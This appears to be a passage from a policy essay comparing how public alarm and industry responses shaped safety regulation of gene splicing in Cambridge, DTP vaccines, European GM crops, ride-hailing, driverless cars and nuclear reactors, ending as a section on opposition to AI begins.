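The taxi union's main argument is about jobs. Its president, Bhairavi Desai, calls robotaxis an existential threat to "the idea of this job at all". That is a serious reason to compensate or retrain drivers, but it isn't evidence about crashes. The union also shares other interests with its old opponents. In October it joined Uber and a hedge fund that owns more than 2,000 medallions to ask for a drivers' health fund, after four taxi drivers died at work over the summer. Uber's interest in robotaxis is mixed, because it competes with Waymo but has also offered Waymo's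 cars through its app in Austin.

Schwartz now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers. He still worries about what will happen when ten companies want to enter the New York market, and whether they will all keep to speed limits as Waymo does. Short licences like those TfL gave Uber, with renewal depending on each company's crash record, would address that worry.

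## Public alarm and new safety bodies: gene technology and vaccines

Public alarm over gene splicing and vaccines helped to create institutions that lasted for decades. London already had a regulator that could refuse Uber a licence, but when biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, no public body was responsible for deciding whether they should do it in the middle of a city. American parents who believed a vaccine had injured their child could only go to court. Alarm over genetically modified crops in Europe also produced institutions and strict laws, but these did much less to settle the argument.

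### Gene splicing in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, often by putting a foreign gene into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists worried about it before the public did. In 1974 many of them agreed to put off the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California discussed how to resume them safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1 to P4, and called for weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists with federal grants had to follow the guidelines, but private companies did not.

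When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of its own biologists objected, as did Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group. The group's chapter at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, and drew attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat, according to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it.

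The council also set up a review board of residents, none of them a research scientist. They included a clerk, a physician, a former mayor and a nun who worked as a nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. They cross-examined experts on both sides and, unlike members of university committees, did not have to worry about colleagues losing grants. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead with extra precautions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board.

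The council put the board's proposals into law on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private firms, and added requirements:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- Each institution's biosafety committee had to include a technician and a community member whom the city's health board approved.
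- P3 experiments had to use an especially weak type of bacteria, called EK2.
- Institutions had to test their bacteria for purity and antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether any had survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
- The city banned anything that needed more containment than P3 with EK2. If the NIH relaxed the rules for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change.

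That committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Vellucci first proposed a total ban, which failed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

The critics and the board made a clear difference to the standard, because the wording of the ordinance follows the board's report and the NIH guidelines lacked these requirements. Not all of the requirements originated with the board, whose chairman said the EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study.

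### What became of the Cambridge committee

The alarm was reasonable in 1976, when Nobel prizewinners disagreed about the danger, but it turned out to be mostly wrong. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that the research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere in the world. The Harvard geneticist George Church thinks people worried too much about accidental leaks, while almost everyone ignored the possibility that someone might deliberately use the technique as a weapon.

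It's therefore hard to show that the ordinance reduced harm. Its most useful parts were probably the training and illness reports, which protected the people closest to the bacteria. The ban on the most dangerous work may only have moved it elsewhere. The ordinance also slowed scientists down. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that it forbade work the NIH allowed, and Harvard's Walter Gilbert went to a British biological warfare laboratory to do gene-cloning experiments. The caution that began at Asilomar probably delayed research nationally by two or three years at most.

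By 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to enforce the rules, which a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed. Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, revived the committee. The firm wanted a laboratory close to Harvard and MIT, and its executives reasoned that Cambridge had already fought over gene technology, while neighbouring towns had not. Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but resisted a full public review every year, which might have shut down a plant it had spent millions on. In 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

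A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried two cities that had no rules on gene technology. It gave up on Somerville after failing to convince 200 residents at a meeting. It opened a laboratory in Boston after another fight, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Vellucci privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company for its jobs and tax revenue.

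Industry then spread the Cambridge rules. The state's biotechnology trade group offered towns a model ordinance and later gave its highest rating to towns that had passed one. Banks asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a borrower had its permit. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules of this kind. In Yandle's terms, the firms were "bootleggers", who backed the rules out of self-interest after the "Baptists", the campaigners who had first demanded them, had left. The firms wanted the rules because they made lenders and neighbours less nervous. In Salop and Scheffman's model a firm backs a rule to burden its rivals, whereas these firms wanted protection from a sudden change in public opinion.

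The committee still exists, and 130 companies hold permits in Cambridge. The city's later ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), charges permit holders for the committee's staff and requires them to renew their permits every year. It would also keep the NIH guidelines in force locally if the NIH abolished them.

That clause may soon matter, because on 19 August 2026 the NIH published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines. CITI Program (2026), which trains researchers, says the draft would give institutional biosafety committees more responsibilities. Since June 2025 these committees have had to publish their minutes online. If Cambridge treats the new policy as an amendment, it applies there unless the health commissioner objects within 60 days. If the city treats it as an abolition, the old guidelines stay in force. Either way, local committees seem likely to continue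 after the guidelines that set them up are replaced.

### The parents' campaign over whooping-cough vaccine

The campaign over whooping-cough vaccine began with reported injuries, some of which were real. The United States recorded around 200,000 cases of whooping cough a year before vaccination and about 3,000 a year by the 1980s. The vaccine, given with those for diphtheria and tetanus as DTP, contained whole killed bacteria and often made babies ill. Cody and colleagues (1981) followed 15,752 doses and found that nearly half caused a fever. Nine children had convulsions and nine became limp and unresponsive, a rate of one in 1,750 doses for each. The study found no lasting damage.

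Parents feared a much worse harm, permanent brain damage. A large British study estimated in 1981 that one dose in 310,000 caused it. In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary about children whose parents blamed the vaccine for severe disabilities. Parents who saw it founded Dissatisfied Parents Together. They wanted a safer vaccine, better warnings, records of reactions, and money for injured children. They did not ask the government to withdraw the existing vaccine without a replacement.

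Lawsuits over the DTP vaccine rose from almost none in the late 1970s to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Manufacturers raised the price of a dose from cents to about $11, mostly to cover liability, and some stopped selling it. By the end of 1984 only one company was supplying the country, and federal officials advised doctors to postpone boosters.

In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which let families claim compensation without proving fault, from a fund paid for by a tax on each dose. If a child developed a listed injury within a set time, the law presumed that the vaccine was the cause. In return, families had to go to the fund before they could sue a manufacturer. The Act also required doctors to record batch numbers, report certain reactions and give parents written information, and it required the health secretary to promote vaccines with fewer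 side effects. Manufacturers had an obvious commercial interest in the law, but paediatricians wanted it too, because they were running out of vaccine.

### How much of the fear was justified

The fevers and convulsions were real. In a study of about 680,000 children, Barlow and colleagues (2001) found that the risk of a fever-related seizure was nearly six times higher on the day of a DTP injection. This meant six to nine extra seizures per 100,000 vaccinated children, and the children who had them were no more likely to develop epilepsy or learning problems later.

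Later evidence did not support the claim that DTP causes permanent brain damage. Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene that causes a severe childhood epilepsy. The vaccine may have triggered their first seizure, but they would almost certainly have developed the disease anyway. In 1995, before this study, the government had already narrowed the list of injuries it presumed DTP to cause.

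The parents were therefore wrong about the worst harm but right that the vaccine had harsher side effects than necessary, since a better one already existed. Japan had suspended its whole-cell vaccine in 1975 after two infants died, and vaccination rates collapsed. In 1979 more than 13,000 people there caught whooping cough and 41 died. In 1981 Japan switched to an acellular vaccine, which contains a few purified proteins instead of whole bacteria. American regulators approved this type for older children in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and within a few years it had replaced the whole-cell vaccine.

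The acellular whooping-cough vaccine was clearly gentler than the whole-cell vaccine it replaced. After Canada switched to it, hospital admissions for fever-related seizures following vaccination fell by 79 percent, and reports of limp, unresponsive episodes fell by 60 to 67 percent (Le Saux et al., 2003).

The acellular vaccine also seemed to protect better in trials. Greco and colleagues (1996) found in Italy that two acellular vaccines each prevented 84 percent of whooping cough cases, while an American whole-cell vaccine prevented only 36 percent. A Swedish trial that year found 85 percent for the best acellular vaccine and 48 percent for the same whole-cell product. But that product was unusually weak, which made the acellular vaccines look better by comparison. The trials also followed children for only about two years.

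### Protection that faded

Klein and colleagues (2012) studied Californian children who had received all five doses of the acellular whooping cough vaccine. The children's odds of catching the disease rose by 42 percent each year after the last dose, so after five years they were about 5.8 times as high (1.42⁵). If the vaccine is 95 percent effective at first, a vaccinated child's odds start at 0.05 times those of an unvaccinated child and rise to 0.29 times (0.05 × 5.8) after five years, which means effectiveness falls to about 71 percent.

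In a second study by Klein's group, the odds of whooping cough were more than five times as high in teenagers who had received four acellular doses in early childhood as in those who had received four whole-cell doses. A 2014 experiment on baboons found that acellular vaccine kept the animals from getting ill but did not stop them from catching and spreading the bacteria.

In 2012 the United States recorded more than 48,000 cases of whooping cough, the most since 1955, and 20 deaths, mostly of babies too young to have had their vaccinations. The new vaccine did not cause the whole increase, since doctors had better tests and looked for the disease more often. But if it caused a fair share, the switch led to thousands of extra cases in bad years and probably some deaths. With about four million births a year, it also prevented perhaps 240 to 360 fever-related seizures annually, nearly all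 harmless in the long run, and many miserable nights. Counting only injuries, the vaccine introduced as safer may have done more harm than the one it replaced.

That count leaves out parents who would have refused the old vaccine. In Britain, coverage fell from about 80 percent to about 30 percent after a similar scare in the 1970s, and two large epidemics followed. Gangarosa and colleagues (1998) compared countries and found 10 to 100 times less whooping cough where vaccination stayed high. If the switch prevented even a smaller drop in coverage in America, it saved lives. Yet American coverage stayed high through the 1980s on the old vaccine, probably because schools required it. The World Health Organization still advises countries that use whole-cell vaccine for infants to keep it. I think the switch was defensible, but not the clear gain in safety that its supporters expected.

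### What the 1986 law left behind

The law's reporting duties led to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two federal health agencies set up in 1990 to replace separate schemes. Anyone can file a report, so a report shows only that something happened after a vaccination. The system is useful for spotting unusual patterns, but it can't measure how often a vaccine causes an injury, and campaigners often misuse its totals.

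By July 1999 the US system for reporting vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Officials suspended its use within a year of licensing, and later studies estimated the risk at about one in 10,000. This is the clearest case in which the new safety bodies stopped an injury that would otherwise have continued. The suspension also did harm, because rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year in poor countries, where even RotaShield would have saved far more lives than it took. Replacements did not arrive until 2006, after manufacturers had tested each of them on more than 60,000 infants to look for the same side effect.

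The compensation fund had paid more than $5 billion by 2025, some of it for injuries that DTP probably did not cause. In exchange, vaccines stayed on the market. The law's weakest part was the duty to keep looking for safer vaccines. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, a DTP case, that families could not sue over a vaccine's design. That left the health department as the main source of pressure for safer vaccines, but the task force that the law created for this purpose had lapsed in 1998. It returned only in August 2025, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a health secretary who had long campaigned against vaccines.

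### Modified crops in Europe

European governments began approving genetically modified crops in the 1990s with little public interest. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. American modified soya reached European shops later that year, and in early 1997 scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep. These events made official promises about food hard to believe, though they were not evidence about the crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients.

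The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until stricter laws were in place. The halt lasted until May 2004. Green parties in several governments helped the environmental groups, as did the Union's rules, which let a minority of countries hold up a decision.

The new laws were strict. A 2001 directive required a fuller assessment of environmental risk, monitoring after approval and time-limited permits. Two regulations of 2003 required approval for genetically modified food and animal feed, records tracing these products from farm to shop, and a label on any food in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient was modified. Meat and milk from animals that ate modified feed needed no label. The European Food Safety Authority, which the Union created in 2002 largely because of mad cow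 disease, assesses the science, and the member states then vote on approval.

The laws met most of what the five governments had asked for, but many governments kept voting against approvals even when the Authority found a crop safe. The votes usually ended without the required majority either way, so the decision passed to the European Commission, the Union's executive, which approved the crop. Since 2015 countries have been able to ban cultivation without giving a safety reason, and more than half have done so at least in part. In 2018 Europe grew about 100,000 hectares of modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

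### What the research found

Opponents warned mainly of danger to people who ate the crops, but researchers have not found such a danger. The American National Academies of Sciences (2016) reviewed hundreds of studies and compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. The review found no sign of a difference in health risk.

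The environmental warning was better founded. Between 1999 and 2003, Britain ran a large experiment in which farmers split fields between ordinary crops and crops modified to tolerate a weedkiller. The modified beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for insects and birds, while the modified maize left more. A worried public needed this sort of evidence, and the industry agreed not to sell the crops in Britain until the results were in. Yet in July 1999 Greenpeace activists cut down one of the trial fields in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them, but people who wanted the evidence would have let the maize grow. In America, heavy use of one weedkiller has also bred resistant weeds.

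The rules may have protected some European wildlife, but there is no evidence that they protected any people. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that modified crops had cut pesticide use by 37 percent and raised yields by 22 percent on average. The gains were largest for insect-resistant crops and in poorer countries, so European farmers probably missed out on smaller gains. Europe also kept importing modified soya for animal feed, leaving the benefits and weed problems of growing it to other continents. Companies moved too, including the German chemical firm BASF, which announced in 2012 that it was shifting its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina.

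### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Newer methods such as CRISPR, which researchers described in 2012, can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the old law covered these plants too. A French small farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, had brought the case with other groups, so a lawsuit by opponents decided which standard applied.

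The European Union adopted a new regulation on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules apply until then, according to the European Commission. The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. Category 2 plants have larger changes and still need a risk assessment and approval.

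Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at Parliament's request, category 1 excludes plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide. This exception departs from the law's aim of judging a plant by its genes instead of by how breeders made it, since a breeder can produce a weedkiller-tolerant plant by conventional breeding without the approval that excluded plants need. But it addresses the one environmental concern that the British trials supported, so it's arguably better targeted than the 2001 directive.

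Organic farmers still can't use the edited plants, and the Union has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. In a statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

### Why Europe's argument did not end

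Cambridge's review board had to decide only whether the research was safe enough for the city, and the American parents made a few demands that a law could meet. European campaigners asked for labels, liability, freedom from corporate control of seeds and no modified crops at all, and a safety agency can meet only some of those demands.

The European Food Safety Authority has many experts, but the ministers who made the decision did not have to question them. They could read a scientific opinion, vote against it and never explain what evidence would have changed their minds. In Cambridge, the same residents heard both sides, asked their own questions and then had to sign a verdict. The nuclear hearings similarly forced engineers to defend their calculations, but left the verdict to the agency.

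In every case, some opponents would have refused any version of the technology. Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after his ban had failed, and Dissatisfied Parents Together later became the National Vaccine Information Center, which campaigns against compulsory vaccination. The outcome depended on whether such opponents could block a settlement by themselves. Vellucci had one vote in nine, and in Congress the parents needed the support of doctors and manufacturers. In Europe a minority of governments could stop an approval, so nobody had to win over the opponents who might have settled for a safer crop.

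Money probably mattered as well. Biogen wanted Cambridge's committee to survive and vaccine makers wanted the compensation fund, while seed companies could sell elsewhere. European shoppers also had little reason to compromise, because the first modified crops offered them only slightly cheaper ingredients, whereas parents who rejected a vaccine risked their children catching whooping cough.

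## How supporters respond: pre-emption, withdrawal and looser licensing

Whether a rule won by opponents lasts depends on how the technology's supporters respond. Seed companies mostly responded to Europe's rules by selling elsewhere. Other industries have asked a higher level of government to override such rules (pre-emption) or have pressed politicians to make licensing easier.

### How Texas overrode Austin

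A year after Austin voted to keep fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, the Texas Legislature passed House Bill 100, which took away cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May 2017, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day. The law also ended fingerprinting in Houston, which had required it since 2014.

The state kept a good deal of safety regulation. Companies must check each driver's driving record and search a national criminal database and the national sex-offender register. They must reject anyone with more than three moving violations in three years, or a conviction in the past seven years for offences such as drunk driving or violence. A separate 2015 Texas law already required $1 million of insurance during a trip and less while the driver waits for a request.

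By 2018, 41 states had overridden local ride-hailing rules to some degree, according to the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group that opposed these laws. Most of the laws, like the one in Texas, required checks run by the companies, minimum vehicle standards and insurance. The insurance rule closed the gap that Sofia Liu's death in San Francisco had exposed. Uber, Lyft and several large insurers agreed on model wording for it in 2015, and most states adopted something close to that wording. The state laws took power from city councils, but they also gave many towns their first safety rules for ride-hailing.

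Pre-emption doesn't have to weaken a standard, since a state can be stricter than its cities, as Massachusetts was when it ran its own checks on drivers. In Texas the ride-hailing companies won because they hired dozens of lobbyists. But it's hard to say how much passengers' safety suffered, because nobody seems to have compared assaults or crashes in Austin before and after the change.

### The year without Uber and Lyft

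Austin's city council did not drop its fingerprinting rule after Uber and Lyft left. Smaller apps that accepted the rule took over part of the business. A survey of more than 1,800 former Uber and Lyft users, led by the transport researcher Robert Hampshire, found that about 42 percent had switched to one of these apps, 41 percent had gone back to driving themselves, and only 3 percent had moved to public transport. The survey didn't measure how many of those who went back to driving had been drinking, which matters most for road deaths.

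The withdrawal gave state lawmakers a reason to act. The companies also gave up fairly little by leaving, because Austin had fewer than a million people and a sympathetic legislature was due to meet within months. RideAustin, a local non-profit that had obeyed the city's rule, gained only a year's head start by doing so. It lost much of its business when Uber and Lyft came back, and it closed in 2020.

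Threats to leave had mixed results elsewhere. Uber left San Antonio in 2015 and returned the same year, after the city made fingerprinting voluntary. Chicago dropped a fingerprint proposal in 2016 when Uber and Lyft threatened to leave. Uber also threatened to leave Houston, but stayed. New York has long fingerprinted its drivers without losing Uber. Firms seem to leave where the market is small enough to give up for a while, so a large city can probably insist on a stricter rule than a small one.

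### The SELF DRIVE Act

Makers of driverless cars want Congress to override state and local rules, as the Texas Legislature overrode city rules for Uber. Some AI companies have asked Congress to do the same to state AI laws. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced his latest bill for driverless cars on 5 February 2026. Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces the text. Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case for a driverless vehicle, a state or city could not prohibit "in whole or in part" its manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce. States also could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them. They would keep their powers over traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance, congestion and general consumer protection, and injured people could still sue.

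Under the federal bill, California would lose part of the system it adopted in April 2026. It would largely have to stop requiring crash reports, but the bill doesn't forbid states to ask for total miles or for reports of cars that get stuck. It is less clear whether California could keep its permits. A rule that keeps a truck from operating commercially until its maker has completed a million test miles looks like a partial ban, but California could argue that the rule regulates driving, not sale. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as pre-empting all state and local rules on driverless vehicles, which goes further than the text does. The committee also saw a direct conflict over manual controls, because the federal bill would let some vehicles omit them and SB 1246 required them at the time.

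In return for these limits on the states, manufacturers would have new federal duties:

- They could not sell a driverless vehicle without a safety case, which must explain among other things how it detects pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles and how it obeys local traffic law.
- Passengers would need a way to order the car to stop safely and to get out.
- Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a national database, normally within 30 days, and state agencies could see the data.
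- Every quarter they would report the miles driven, though only for five years after the rule came into being.

These duties have weak points. The manufacturer writes the safety case and has to hand it over only if the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asks for it. WardsAuto reported that the January draft would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. Their evidence has to support only their own conclusion that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", whereas a separate highway bill would require makers of driverless trucks to show "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human driver, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The five-year limit on mileage reports is also a mistake, because measuring fatal crash rates takes a very large number of miles.

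The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the bill because it would replace a patchwork of rules with a single set. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that some of the proposals before Congress would eliminate state and local laws that had long protected road users. Both points are reasonable. A company can hardly redesign its trucks for each state, but so far the states have supplied most of the rules for driverless vehicles, and the bill would restrict them before the federal replacement existed. The safety case would be compulsory from the start, but NHTSA would have until September 2027 to turn it into a full standard.

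Opponents have stopped this kind of bill before. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* recounts that the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act unanimously in 2017, but the Senate's version never reached a vote. Cities and safety groups objected to its pre-emption clause, trial lawyers objected to agreements that would send disputes to private arbitration, and cyclists objected to the lack of protection for people outside the car. By December 2018 the drafters had added deadlines for new safety standards and put the word "passenger" throughout the bill to reassure truck drivers' unions, but three senators still refused to support it. A 2021 version also failed. The opponents preserved the state powers under which California wrote its rules, but also left the country without a federal safety case.

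The 2026 bill has also stalled. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, after an industry group that includes Waymo's parent company pushed for it and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted no, though she still expected both parties to agree on a law eventually. The unofficial tracker Congress Docket shows no later step for the bill, while a companion bill on vehicle safety passed the full committee by 48 votes to 1.

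The highway bill went a little further, clearing its House committee in May. It would let federal officials override some state rules on driverless trucks, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The industry has largely supported it, even though it would also require a human operator on driverless school buses and on vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The full House never voted on it, according to Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026), and Davis's group, Transportation for America, wants it abandoned. In September Congress extended the existing highway programmes only to 11 December (Obando, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the House. Davis writes that the Democrat likely to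 lead the transportation committee wants to start again from the same highway bill.

NHTSA can do much of this without Congress. It has proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from rules about windscreen wipers, gear displays and brake pedals, and in July it was drafting standards for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Under existing law, if a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. So a new federal standard on driving behaviour could displace state ones even if the SELF DRIVE Act never passes.

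### The backfit rule

A utility cannot move a half-built reactor to a friendlier state, so nuclear companies have concentrated on influencing the regulator. Worry about excessive regulation is as old as the industry. Walker and Wellock write that in 1955 the atomic energy commissioner Willard Libby feared nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

After Three Mile Island, utilities complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept ordering expensive changes to plants it had already approved. In 1985 the NRC adopted a strict version of its backfit rule. The agency could demand a change only if a systematic analysis showed that the change would substantially increase public protection and that the increase justified the cost.

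The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the emergency-cooling hearings, sued, and in August 1987 the D.C. Circuit threw out the 1985 rule because it blurred two levels of safety that the judges read in the Atomic Energy Act. Every plant must give the public "adequate protection", and the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what that means or whether to enforce it. The NRC may also require safety beyond that level, and may weigh the cost when it does.

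The NRC reissued the rule in 1988, stating clearly that the agency needs no cost analysis for a change that adequate protection requires, that redefines adequate protection, or that makes a plant comply with existing rules. The Union sued again and lost in 1989. Its first suit had still won a minimum level of safety that a utility can't avoid on grounds of cost. But the NRC has never put a general number on adequate protection, so it sets that minimum case by case.

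An invented example shows what the cost test does above that level. Suppose a plant with 20 years left to run has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the public to 2 million person-rem (the radiation doses of everyone affected, added together). A proposed change would halve that chance. The dose it avoids, on average, is

0.00005 × 20 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 person-rem

The NRC now values each person-rem at $5,200, which makes the change worth about $10 million, plus any property damage it prevents. At the older value of $2,000, it would have been worth $4 million, and a change costing $7 million would have failed the test. At the current value, if the accident were ten times less likely, the benefit would be about $1 million. The test therefore blocks more changes as plants become safer. This is sensible if the estimated chance of an accident is right, but such estimates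 come from models, and engineers before 1979 had not foreseen that operators would turn the emergency cooling down.

The NRC applied the rule after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. In 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators, and some older plants to install more reliable vents. It treated both as matters of adequate protection, so it did not consider cost. Its staff then recommended filters on the vents of similar plants, to catch radioactive material during a meltdown. The calculated benefits were less than the cost, and in 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters, although several European countries already required them. No American plant has since had an accident in which filters would have mattered.

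### Faster licences and shorter hearings

Both parties backed the next round of loosening. President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024, after the Senate passed it 88 to 2. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. It also cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and set a deadline of about 25 months for licensing an approved design at an existing nuclear site.

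President Trump went much further. In an executive order of 23 May 2025 he gave the NRC 18 months at most to decide on an application for a new reactor. He also told it to:

- reconsider its assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small, and its policy of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable;
- set stricter limits on when it may demand design changes during construction;
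- create a quick route for designs that the energy or defence departments have tested;
- streamline public hearings;
- reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows.

The order required the NRC to propose the rules within nine months and finish them within 18 months, by late November 2026, so the agency had to rewrite much of its rulebook at once. It was already drafting Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, because Congress had required one in 2019.

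The NRC can shorten hearings but can't abolish them by rule, because the Atomic Energy Act gives people who may be affected by a plant the right to ask for one. It has narrowed them before. Since 1989 opponents have had to show a genuine factual dispute before a board admits their objection. Since 2004 judges have asked most of the questions themselves, and the parties have seldom been able to cross-examine each other's witnesses. Opponents lost court challenges to both changes. An 18-month limit on the whole review leaves them less time to find an expert and read the application, even if the legal right to a hearing stays the same.

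Supporters regard all this as a correction. According to the order, only two of the reactors whose construction the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. As with the delays that opponents cause, the net effect of looser licensing depends on what generates the power while a reactor is delayed. If it is coal, looser licensing that saved one year would do more good than harm over a reactor's life, unless it raised the yearly chance of an accident killing 10,000 people by more than about 1 in 2,500. If it is gas, which causes roughly 3 deaths per TWh, the limit is about 1 in 20,000. Designers of modern reactors usually estimate that the yearly chance of any meltdown is well below either figure.

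That calculation assumes that licensing is what delays reactors. The NRC's staff took about a year and a half to review the safety of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, a new type cooled by liquid sodium, and finished before most of the new rules existed. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with hearings. If the old rules already allowed a quick review, weakening them may save little time.

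Critics of the order think it removes safeguards that worked. They can point to the advisory committee, which warned about melted cores in 1966, years before the public hearings on emergency cooling. They can also point to Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to save the company money. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a reason, which may make other commissioners less willing to vote against a licence.

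The radiation policy gives both sides weaker support. In 2021 the NRC refused petitions to drop its assumption that even small doses carry some risk, because it found the evidence for a safe threshold insufficient. That evidence had changed little by 2025, when a different president was in office. However, the 1971 limits, which reflected the same thinking, mostly matched what plants were already releasing, so relaxing them might not do much harm or save much money.

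The case for speeding up reviews is therefore stronger than the case for weakening the people who check them. Paperwork can move faster while outside experts still look for neglected faults, and the ADVANCE Act did not change the experts' role.

### Which rules last

Specific technical rules often survive a change of political mood. The temperature limit on fuel cladding survived the backfit rule and every licensing reform up to 2024, probably because the industry had designed its fuel around it. Ride-hailing insurance rules survived because the companies and the insurers had helped to write them. Similarly, a requirement for a human driver in every truck failed in California, while a narrower requirement for a person on school buses and hazardous loads got into the highway bill, which the industry mostly supports.

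Austin's fingerprint rule was as specific as any of these, but it lasted less than 18 months. It burdened casual drivers, whom the companies needed, and the companies could reach lawmakers who could cancel it.

Some blanket restrictions have lasted. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of their waste. Utilities argued that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed on that point but upheld the ban because California had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become a financial burden on customers. The ban is still in force. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed similar bans between 2016 and 2022, so whether a ban lasts also depends on whether voters still want it.

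The California ruling gives opponents a reason to present safety rules as rules about something else. The SELF DRIVE Act could have the same effect, because it leaves congestion and insurance to the states. A city that wanted fewer driverless cars would have a better chance if it complained about traffic, even if it was mainly worried about crashes, and it would then collect evidence about traffic instead of crashes.

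## Opposition to AI and the rules that have followed

People object to AI for different reasons. Screenwriters fear studios will replace them, authors want payment for the books that AI companies copied, and homeowners don't want a data centre next door. Parents blame chatbots for harming their children. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill everyone. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," said Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She thought it was harder for opponents to say what they did want.

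### The opponents and their demands

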